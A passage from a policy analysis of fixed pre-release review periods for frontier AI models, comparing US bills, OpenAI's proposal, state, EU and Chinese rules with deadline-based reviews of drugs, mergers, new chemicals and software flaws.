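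Both periods are minimums, whereas the June order's 30 days are a maximum. A minimum prevents a developer from coming to testers only three days before launch, which the order allows. But 21 calendar days contain only 15 working days, five fewer than evaluators recommend. The 45-day bill would allow 20 working days for testing and at least two weeks for repairs.

The July bill would oblige the developer to give the NSA access but wouldn't oblige the agency to test anything, although the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes the bill as creating an "NSA-led mandatory pre-deployment testing process". If the agency were busy, the 21 days could pass without a test, and the developer could still release the model.

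It is much harder to predict which models the bill would cover. The bill applies to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would determine which abilities count. The commerce secretary would have 90 days to set up the board, but the access rule would not have a delayed start, so developers would at first have to judge for themselves. The bill also doesn't settle whether a routine update counts as a new model and needs another 21 days.

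A developer that sells early access to fifty partner companies has arguably put its model into commerce, so the NSA would have to receive the model 21 days before those companies. On a narrower reading, only public release counts, and partner access could overlap with the NSA's 21 days. Warner's bill separately calls for a secure test bed where critical infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could see how a model affects their systems before its public release. The test bed would give some defenders a head start, but within the same 21 days unless the developer submitted the model earlier.

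The minimum fine is small for a large developer. A company that breaks the 21-day rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without security guidance from the NSA, or $2.1 million over 21 days. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, the extra revenue would cover that in about six hours. But the fine has no maximum and the NSA has no deadline for giving its guidance, so the total could grow.

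A company could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning from the attorney general. Withdrawal would probably deter a large developer more than the minimum fine, because sales of the model would stop.

Warner criticizes the current system partly over timing. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) says that in August he and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration over its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models. Schatz puts more weight on the danger. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports his view that Congress needs to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

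Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the 45-day bill on 29 September, the same day the leading AI companies signed their accord with Trump. Cruz had spent part of that month negotiating another bill on the subject.

### The Senate draft with a power to block

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Cruz was working on it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Four days later they had published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gave the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

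The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

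None of the reported terms specifies a number of days. This matters more here than in Warner's bill because a reviewer that can block a release can also delay one. The right to go to court helps a company once officials have decided, but it would do little for a company still waiting for a decision unless the bill also gave officials a deadline or let the release go ahead in the meantime.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for more testing before deployment in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, but didn't ask for a set period (ARI, 2026). They also asked for binding standards written by the government, independent evaluation of models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. According to Stan, the negotiators fought mainly over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers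 work with government experts.

An earlier bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would settle that question in the government's favour. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems cross a computing threshold would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. A company's release plans would then depend on how quickly the department worked, unless Congress also set it a deadline.

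### The 90-day review of 2024

Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the 2024 Senate bill that December with senators from both parties. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to design a test for risks from hacking and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers would run the test themselves, notify the office and send in their results. The office could then review the model and prohibit its deployment if the safeguards against those risks were too weak.

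The office had to finish its review within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice, but it had no deadline for accepting the notice. The office could also ask for more material during the review. The bill didn't let it pause the 90 days while it waited, so a slow answer from the developer would have left less time for the review.

The bill had no clause that kept a model off the market during the review. It banned the deployment of a model that the office "has prohibited", which didn't cover a model still under review, so a developer could apparently have released a model the day after sending its notice. The commerce secretary could issue regulations on the timing of the developer's duties, and a regulation requiring notice well before release might have closed this gap. Without one, the 90 days limited how long the review could take but didn't require the developer to wait.

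Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison, so a cautious developer would have waited for the result. If the office had accepted the developer's notice on 1 March, the review would have had to end by 29 May, and the office would have had until 3 June to report the result.

A refusal could have taken much longer to resolve. The developer could ask for a second review, which could again take 90 days plus 5 for the result, and then appeal to the commerce secretary, who had another 90 days. Including the first review, the developer could wait 280 days for the department's final answer if every stage ran to its limit with no gaps between them, and competitors might have released two or three newer models in that time.

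The bill also let the office skip reviewing a model without telling the developer. A company that heard nothing in the first month wouldn't know whether officials were testing its model or had decided not to. Requiring the office to announce its choice within a week would have given most developers the predictability they wanted with almost no loss of safety.

### Reports and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside testers. A developer could publish the report at launch, so readers would have no time to respond before customers had the model.

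The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety practices continuously and report at least every six months. These reports don't have to coincide with releases. If a developer launched a model the week after a report, the next one wouldn't be due for almost six months, though the organisation could report sooner.

The bill is clearer than the June order about a partner stage. Giving a model to partners for their own use counts as deployment, so the report would be due then, but giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. If security or national security required confidentiality, the developer could send the report privately to the Commerce Department and publish it at the wider release. A developer could therefore run a programme like Project Glasswing for as long as it liked.

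The time limits in the FRONTIER Act apply to emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, then renew that order any number of times for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

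Such orders would give a developer much more to plan with than Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June directive, which ran "until further notice". The secretary would have to describe what created the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. If a repair could solve the problem, the order would have to describe the repair. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift the order. If those rules had applied to Fable 5 and Anthropic had asked on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to answer by 26 June, four days before he withdrew the controls, though he could have refused.

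A developer could also demand a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. Courts couldn't review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge reviewed the secretary's reasons.

The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from using other laws to do the same thing, but the wording may leave a loophole. Lutnick justified his directive by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. A future secretary could argue that such a risk is an export problem, so the limits don't apply. Courts would have to decide whether export risk and catastrophic risk were separate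 grounds in that case.

### What OpenAI's deadline would do

OpenAI proposes letting developers release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, but this would create a fixed window only if Congress set the number of days. The framework also leaves open when developers would have to start submitting models, because OpenAI proposes no test for when CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.

Khan thought the evaluation would work more like testing by a well-funded government team, with a duty to disclose, than like a condition for release. A developer that rejected CAISI's advice would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan considered this workable for most of the framework but weak against the worst risks, because lawsuits and disclosure can't undo a catastrophe.

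In defence of OpenAI's approach, the same design keeps a single agency from holding up a product for political reasons, which Khan accepted as a legitimate aim. Congress would also see that CAISI needed more staff if it repeatedly missed deadlines, whereas an agency that can delay releases can hide a staff shortage behind longer reviews.

The missed-deadline rule could allow release after a delay that the developer caused. OpenAI lists shortages of staff and hardware among the reasons that would allow release, but ends the list with "other constraints", which is broad enough to include such a delay. If CAISI asked for a version of the model without safeguards and the company took ten days to provide it, CAISI would have ten fewer days for testing. Congress could fix this with a small change that pauses the deadline when a developer answers late but still counts every day of delay that CAISI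 caused.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. The framework calls for Congress to set clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. OpenAI released or planned four flagship versions between June and November 2026, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If each needed a 30-day review, the company would have had a model under review for about four of those months. If only the first needed one, CAISI might have missed the change between a safe version and one like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI considered unfit for release.

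Khan doubted that CAISI could do the work soon. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan thought the shortage would be of experts rather than computing power. The framework also relies on concepts that nobody has defined well, such as "severe risk", and on measurements that don't yet exist for AI systems that improve themselves. Evaluators can't reliably finish a test in 30 days if they haven't agreed on what they are testing for.

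### What the states require at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for much of the FRONTIER Act. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the report, the largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These requirements do not delay a release that the developer has prepared for.

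According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and has public bodies check their claims. This lets the state learn more about the risks before deciding on stricter rules. A waiting period would fit this approach badly, because officials would already need to know how long a proper check takes to set its length.

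New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. These deadlines apply only after an incident. Like California, New York and Illinois require only disclosure at release, so a developer with its documents ready can launch without waiting for an official.

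If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states would find it hard to add a waiting period before release. They could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They also couldn't address catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain approval, or hand over a model for testing, as a condition of release, although the act doesn't create a review of this kind itself.

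Developers have a fair argument for a single national rule. If California required 30 days with its testers and New York required 45 with different ones, a company would have to meet both requirements before selling nationally. But Khan warned that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal officials have working standards, the country could lose rules that are already operating.

### Europe's notice without a wait

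The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for systemic risk, but this deadline doesn't delay release. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers usually plan their computing in advance, so they may have to give notice during training, months before launch.

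The Commission then knows that a model is coming, but the Act doesn't require it to approve the model, so the developer doesn't have to wait for officials before releasing it. The Commission can act later, including by requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers also send a model report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. In that case, the office may receive the full account of the risks about three weeks after customers receive the model.

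The same code suggests 20 business days for most model evaluations, so a developer that follows it may well spend a month on tests. But the developer decides when those days start and doesn't have to give officials the model during that time. Companies can predict the timing because the public authority has so little control over it.

### China's registration before launch

China comes closer to requiring a wait. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees both.

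The official timetable comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that predate the 2023 measures. A company must file within 10 working days of starting its service, so the rules allow it to launch first. Once the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to register the algorithm. If material is missing, the regulator has the same period to explain why it won't register the algorithm. In practice, companies offering chatbots to the public have waited for the regulator's clearance before launching. The 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment.

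Evidence on actual waits is patchy, but it suggests months rather than six weeks. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, more than five months later. That gap overstates the length of the review, since the measures took effect only in mid-August. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed its first review for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months.

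Other disputes can also delay a review that has no deadline. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that trade tensions with the United States were holding up the regulator's approval of AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba. If that account is right, making the product safer would not have shortened the wait.

China's waits are a poor guide to how long an American safety review would take, because the Chinese assessment largely covers what a model will write, especially about politics, while American testers mostly look for dangerous abilities. The Chinese process is more useful for showing that a 30-day deadline for one step does little to limit the total wait if another step has no deadline, a flaw it shares with the Dallas licensing scheme for adult bookshops.

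### Where the proposals stand after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then lapses. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go through the whole process again.

| Proposal | Wait before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
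| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | At least 45 days | Not law; Cruz objected in September |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act | At least 21 days | Not law; introduced on 21 July |
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No period reported, but a power to block | Not law; no published text by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | None, only a report | Not law; introduced in July |
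| 2024 Senate bill | None stated, but a review of up to 90 days | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| OpenAI's framework | Until CAISI finishes or a deadline passes | A company's proposal, not a bill |

The change of control most helps the bills with a waiting period, because Warner, Schatz and Kim will be in the majority and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. But a legislative tracker, FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors for Warner's 21-day bill and no action after its introduction. Warner has also backed two different lengths in the same year, so even he may not regard 21 days as settled.

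Democrats don't agree on a single plan either. The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, which could make it easier to revive. A new version could keep its reports and add a waiting period. Any of these bills would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Until one becomes law, the American window remains the voluntary one Trump set in June.

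## What do fixed review periods in other fields show?

Nobody has yet tried the 21-, 45- or 90-day review periods in the Senate bills on an AI model, but reviewers in other fields have worked to fixed periods for decades. American regulators use them for new drugs, company mergers and new chemicals, and a team at Google imposes one on software makers whose products have security flaws. The drug regulator meets its deadlines more than 90% of the time, while the chemicals regulator has typically met its own less than 10% of the time.

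### Drug approval

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the FDA promised to decide most applications by a set date. It now aims to decide 90% of applications on time, within six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions that existing drugs treat badly or not at all, and ten months for the rest (twelve until 1997).

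The FDA's review period is somewhat flexible. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the six or ten months start only after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. The FDA can add three months if the company submits a major amendment, as Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains. The FDA can also meet its goal without approving the drug, by sending a letter that lists the application's deficiencies. The company then has to fix them and resubmit, which starts a new review of two or six months. If the FDA misses its date, the drug stays off the market.

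Reviews got much faster. The median time to approval was 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the act, according to the medical review article *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. In 2024 it was 11.7 months for novel drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. But the deadline came with a lot of money. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, and the FDA's drug centre had more than twice as many staff in 2005 as in 1981. The deadline might have done very little without enough reviewers to meet it.

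The timing of FDA decisions is also fairly predictable. Of the new-ingredient drugs and biological products filed in the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA acted on time for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. Approval on the first attempt was less certain, at 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones. A drug company can therefore tell investors when to expect a decision, but it can't safely plan to launch the drug that week.

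The deadline's effect on safety is much more contentious. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more later safety problems among drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it had approved at other times. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of its officials objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

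Carpenter admitted errors in the data and published corrected figures, but he stood by the conclusion. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The near-deadline drugs were also only 28% of the total, not the official's "vast majority", so the two sides were evidently counting different things.

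A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), first looked at when the FDA decides, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month goal existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the goal existed, approvals had been slower in month six than in month four or month eight. This part of the finding is hard to explain without the deadline.

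Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs after approval. Those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that deadlines do the most harm at the end of the review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the label, which tells doctors the dose and the dangers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels as the deadline approached. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

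People notice a missed deadline immediately, and at the time it could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. A mistaken approval may take years to discover, and nobody can be sure that another month of review would have prevented it.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2011 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that it left out obvious confounding factors and used data with several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so the paper is partly the FDA defending its record, but Carpenter had already had to correct one dataset.

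The best independent support comes from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a JAMA study of 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. One explanation is that reviewers finish the easy drugs early and are still debating the hard ones when the deadline arrives. In that case, some of those drugs would have caused problems however long the review had lasted.

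Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 act and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This doesn't contradict the near-deadline result, since the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline made a few worse. The deadline clearly changed when the FDA decides, and it probably made some late decisions worse, but nobody has shown that patients were worse off overall, and some got useful drugs a year sooner.

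Drug reviews are a poor model for the length of an AI window, because drug reviewers mostly check evidence that already exists, while testers of an AI model have to produce much of theirs after the window opens. By the time a company applies to the FDA, it has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, and its application can run to 100,000 pages. If an AI tester's experiment fails on day 20, there is no trial report to rely on instead. The drug also stays the same during the review, while a developer may still be adjusting its model.

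There would also be much less evidence for AI. The two dozen bad outcomes in the corrected 2008 figures came from 13 years of drug approvals. With a handful of frontier models a year, officials could rush every last-day decision for a decade and no one could prove it from the statistics.

### Mergers

American merger review comes closer to what OpenAI has proposed for AI, because the companies can go ahead if the government does nothing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait. The wait is usually 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale, according to the FTC's *FY24 HSR Annual Report for Transmittal to Congress*. If either agency wants to stop the deal, it generally has to ask a court.

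Before the 30 days run out, the investigating agency can issue a Second Request, a demand for more documents and data. The companies then can't close the deal until both have substantially complied and a further period has passed, normally another 30 days. There is no limit on how long compliance takes, and it can involve handing over millions of documents, so a deal that was expected to wait one month may still be waiting after nine.

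Very few deals receive a Second Request. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in the 2025 fiscal year, and the agencies issued 41 Second Requests, or about 2.1%, according to the National Law Review. A company with an ordinary merger can be quite confident of a 30-day wait.

The US antitrust agencies can end the 30-day waiting period early for a harmless deal, but they suspended this practice in February 2021 and restored it only in February 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. For those four years, 30 days was in effect the minimum wait for deals that nobody objected to, even though Congress hadn't changed the timing rule.

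For the other 2%, the statutory period gives very little indication of how long a review will take. The law firm Dechert, which tracks significant merger investigations, has generally put the average at around a year. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* reported that timelines were still long in the third quarter of 2025, even though most outcomes were good for the companies. Investigations most commonly ended without any statement from the agency. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) counted 16 enforcement actions that the agencies announced in 2025. The agencies had been issuing an average of more than 52 Second Requests a year, so outsiders often can't learn why a long investigation ended or what took so long.

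Companies often extend the review themselves. If the agency still has questions on day 28, the buyer can withdraw its notice and refile within two business days without paying another fee, which gives officials a second 30 days. Buyers do this because the likely alternative is a Second Request, which would add a year instead of a month. For example, if the companies file on 1 March, the first period ends on 31 March. If the buyer withdraws that day and refiles on 2 April, the new period runs into early May, and the agency may be satisfied by then.

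Later in an investigation, companies often sign timing agreements, in which they promise not to close the deal for some weeks after they have complied with the agency's requests. They could legally refuse, but the agency would then have to decide quickly whether to sue, and it may well do so. An AI developer with a legal right to release its model on day 30 would face a similar choice if officials asked for two more weeks, especially if the same officials would be reviewing its next model.

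The default has also become less reassuring than it appears. In 2021, during a surge of filings, the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to end, warning that its investigation was still open and that they would close at their own risk. The warning was accurate, since the government can challenge a merger after it closes, but it meant those companies could no longer take the end of the waiting period as a sign that they were safe.

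The comparison with AI fails because the mix of cases is different. A short review period with a long extension works for mergers because about 98% of them don't need the extension. Any sensible threshold for frontier models would select a few systems a year, all because they might be dangerous, so reviewers who could extend the period for hard cases might do so for nearly all of them. A court can also break up a bad merger later, though expensively and imperfectly, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.

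### New chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to review a new chemical before a company may manufacture it. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically met this deadline less than 10% of the time in reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. There were 1,163 of these reviews, according to the National Law Review, and between 53% and 90% took 181 days or more.

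The law lets the EPA extend a review for good cause, but by no more than 90 days in total. More than half of the reviews took at least 181 days, which is longer than the original period and the full extension combined.

Part of the explanation is that the review period can be suspended. Under the EPA's rules, the company that submitted the chemical can ask for a suspension, and the suspended days don't count towards the deadline. An EPA reviewer may prompt the request by telling the company that the assessment is heading towards a restriction, or that the agency needs more data or more time. The company can then agree to suspend, or insist on the deadline and risk an unfavourable decision. For example, if a company submits its notice on 1 March, the 90 days end on 30 May. If it agrees to 60 days of suspension, the deadline moves to 29 July, and a decision on that date still counts as on time.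 Another 60 days would move the deadline to late September.

A review's length can be counted in days on the official clock or in calendar days, and only the calendar days matter to a customer waiting for the product. A regulator's claim to have met its deadlines is hard to interpret without knowing which count the regulator used.

Until June 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical if the 90 days passed and the EPA hadn't acted. Congress then required the agency to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical, and a company now has to wait for it. Borst (2025) noted in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that the EPA has struggled with its deadlines ever since. Reviewers may have slowed down partly because silence no longer means approval. But the same amendment also gave them far more to do, because they could no longer let an unremarkable chemical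 through by leaving it alone, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the delays.

People who deal with the programme disagree about the cause of the delays. The EPA blamed a shortage of staff and money. In its 2025 report, GAO put more weight on management, faulting the agency for lacking a standard review process, which largely matched the manufacturers' view. The American Chemistry Council, which represents those manufacturers, said the EPA had met its deadlines for 28 of 399 chemicals under review, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*. Kyla Bennett of the advocacy group PEER answered that only 36 scientists were handling thousands of requests. Her group also alleges that EPA managers altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, which, if true, means the programme was rushing reviews as well as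 missing deadlines.

The delays can also harm safety. Some manufacturers told GAO that waiting had damaged their relations with customers and kept them out of markets. GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* notes that delays favour chemicals already on sale, and some of the new ones might be safer. The same could happen with AI if a developer had to keep selling an older model with weaker safeguards while a better-protected one was under review.

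Companies have sought shorter reviews. More than half of the applications the EPA receives each year are for exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in small volumes, which have review periods of 30 to 60 days, according to EPA's *Statistics New Chemicals Program*. The agency sometimes grants an exemption only if the company accepts limits on how it uses or disposes of the chemical. An AI developer might similarly call a release a minor update, or offer it to fewer customers, to avoid the full review.

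In one respect, chemicals are a better match for AI than drugs are. A company doesn't have to run a set of safety trials before it notifies the EPA, so reviewers often have little direct evidence and must estimate the risk from similar substances. But the EPA completed nearly 200 of these reviews a year, not counting exemptions, and CAISI would have far fewer models to examine. CAISI would develop a backlog like the EPA's only if its threshold for review were very low or, more plausibly, its staff were very small.

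### Software flaws

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, instead sets a deadline for the vendor that has to fix them. The team tells the vendor about a flaw privately and gives it 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. Publication warns users but also helps attackers, so vendors have a strong reason to hurry.

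This deadline has no legal force, and the vendor never agreed to it. It works because Project Zero can publish the flaw when the time runs out, and has done so even when the vendor was a large company. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft was furious and argued that holding to the date had put customers at risk for the sake of a principle. The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had a patch scheduled.

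Most vendors now meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. By Google's own count, the team reported 376 flaws under this rule from 2019 to 2021, and vendors fixed 351 (93%). In 2021 they took 52 days on average, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Vendors missed both the deadline and the grace period for only one flaw that year, though they needed the grace period for about one in seven. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the deadline helped. Vendors were getting better at patching generally, and they would probably prioritize a report from Google's best-known security team even without a deadline.

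A 2010 statistical study of vendors' patching, by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, offers better evidence that the threat itself matters. They found that once a flaw became public, the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. This supports Project Zero's approach but doesn't quite test it, because the study measured the effect of actual disclosure, whereas a deadline works mostly through fear of disclosure.

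The team has changed its rules several times. At first it published the details soon after a patch came out, even if that was on day 20. It came to think that this encouraged vendors to rush out narrow patches that attackers could get around with small changes, and left users too little time to install them. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days no matter when the patch arrived. In 2021 it separated the time for patching from the time for installation, giving vendors 90 days to make a patch and, if they met that deadline, users 30 more days to install it.

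In July 2025, Google's Project Zero started a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90-day disclosure deadline ends. It gives no technical details, but companies that build on the product can prepare for a patch. An AI developer's customers lack a similar notice when a model goes into review, one that gives a public date without revealing anything dangerous.

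A fixed deadline suits software flaws because they are fairly definite. An engineer can reproduce a flaw, change the code and check that it's gone. A weakness in a model's safeguards is vaguer, since blocking one phrasing of a dangerous request may leave a dozen others that work. A deadline also works only if somebody is available to fix the problem. Microsoft can move engineers onto an urgent patch, but a deadline wouldn't have helped the overloaded volunteers who received Anthropic's bug reports in the spring.

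### Bunching, extensions and what happens at expiry

Here are the four clocks side by side.

| Field | Fixed period | Default at expiry | How the period stretches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 6 or 10 months | The drug stays blocked | Three months for a major amendment, or a new round after a deficiency letter | Over 90% of decisions on time |
| Mergers | Usually 30 days | The deal can close | Second Requests, refiling and timing agreements | About 2% get a Second Request, and the contested ones take around a year |
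| New chemicals | 90 days | The chemical stays blocked, since 2016 | Extensions of up to 90 days in total, and suspensions | Typically under 10% within 90 days |
| Software flaws | 90 days | Google publishes the flaw | A grace period of up to 14 days | Most flaws patched in time |

The bunching of decisions before a deadline is best documented for drugs, but drug reviewers also bunch their decisions when there is no official deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea and found that 18.6% came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also jumped at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in America and before Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these dates is an official deadline, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

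Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the disease treated and other differences between the drugs. They found no sign that December's drugs were harder to review, or that companies timed their applications to get a December decision. They attribute the pattern to officials wanting to finish pending work before a break. They roughly estimate that the surges cause between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many people benefited from getting a drug sooner, so the net harm could be smaller, or the benefits could even outweigh it.

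This weakens one of the better arguments for discretionary windows. Reviewers' time is still limited by holidays, bosses and other work when the date is left open, and the open date mainly prevents outsiders from seeing which date they are rushing to meet. A published deadline at least lets researchers check what happens just before it, as Carpenter's team did.

Extensions occur in all of these fields, and they tend to look voluntary. The merging company refiles, or the chemical company suspends its own review, and each has sound reasons to. This makes extensions hard to prohibit. If the law barred the regulator from extending a review, the company could still offer an extension, and a company that expects to need the regulator's goodwill often will. In the most important cases, the length of the review is therefore negotiated, starting from the period set in law.

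What happens by default when a deadline passes affects who has to worry as the date approaches. A merger agency that lets 30 days pass loses its best chance to stop the deal, so it has to act, whereas an EPA reviewer who lets 90 days pass leaves the company waiting. But the default doesn't fully explain whether reviews finish on time. An unapproved drug stays off the market just as an unapproved chemical does, yet the FDA is nearly always on time. It has money, a large staff, and a reputation for punctuality, on which its funding once directly depended. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* relays an Endpoints News analysis that found the agency met nearly all its commitments on novel drugs even after thousands of employees left in 2025.

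Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on whoever has to do the repair, which the other three mostly do not. A 30-day limit on a government review of an AI model would make the testers hurry. But if they report a serious weakness on day 25 and the developer can release the model on day 30 regardless, the developer has no comparable reason to fix the weakness by then unless it knows that the testers will publish what they found.

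## When is a fixed period the wrong length?

A window of the same number of days for every model will be too long for some releases and too short for others. Congress could answer most of the objections by adding clauses to the rule. But each clause requires someone to make a new decision, and with enough clauses the window becomes discretionary again.

### Small updates and large jumps

OpenAI released its four flagship versions of 2026, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, within about 145 days. Four 45-day reviews held back to back would have taken 180 days, so the company would have had to overlap the reviews, skip a version or slow down, even for updates that changed little. If a model had a new and dangerous ability, however, 45 days might be too short for testers to find the problem and engineers to try to fix it.

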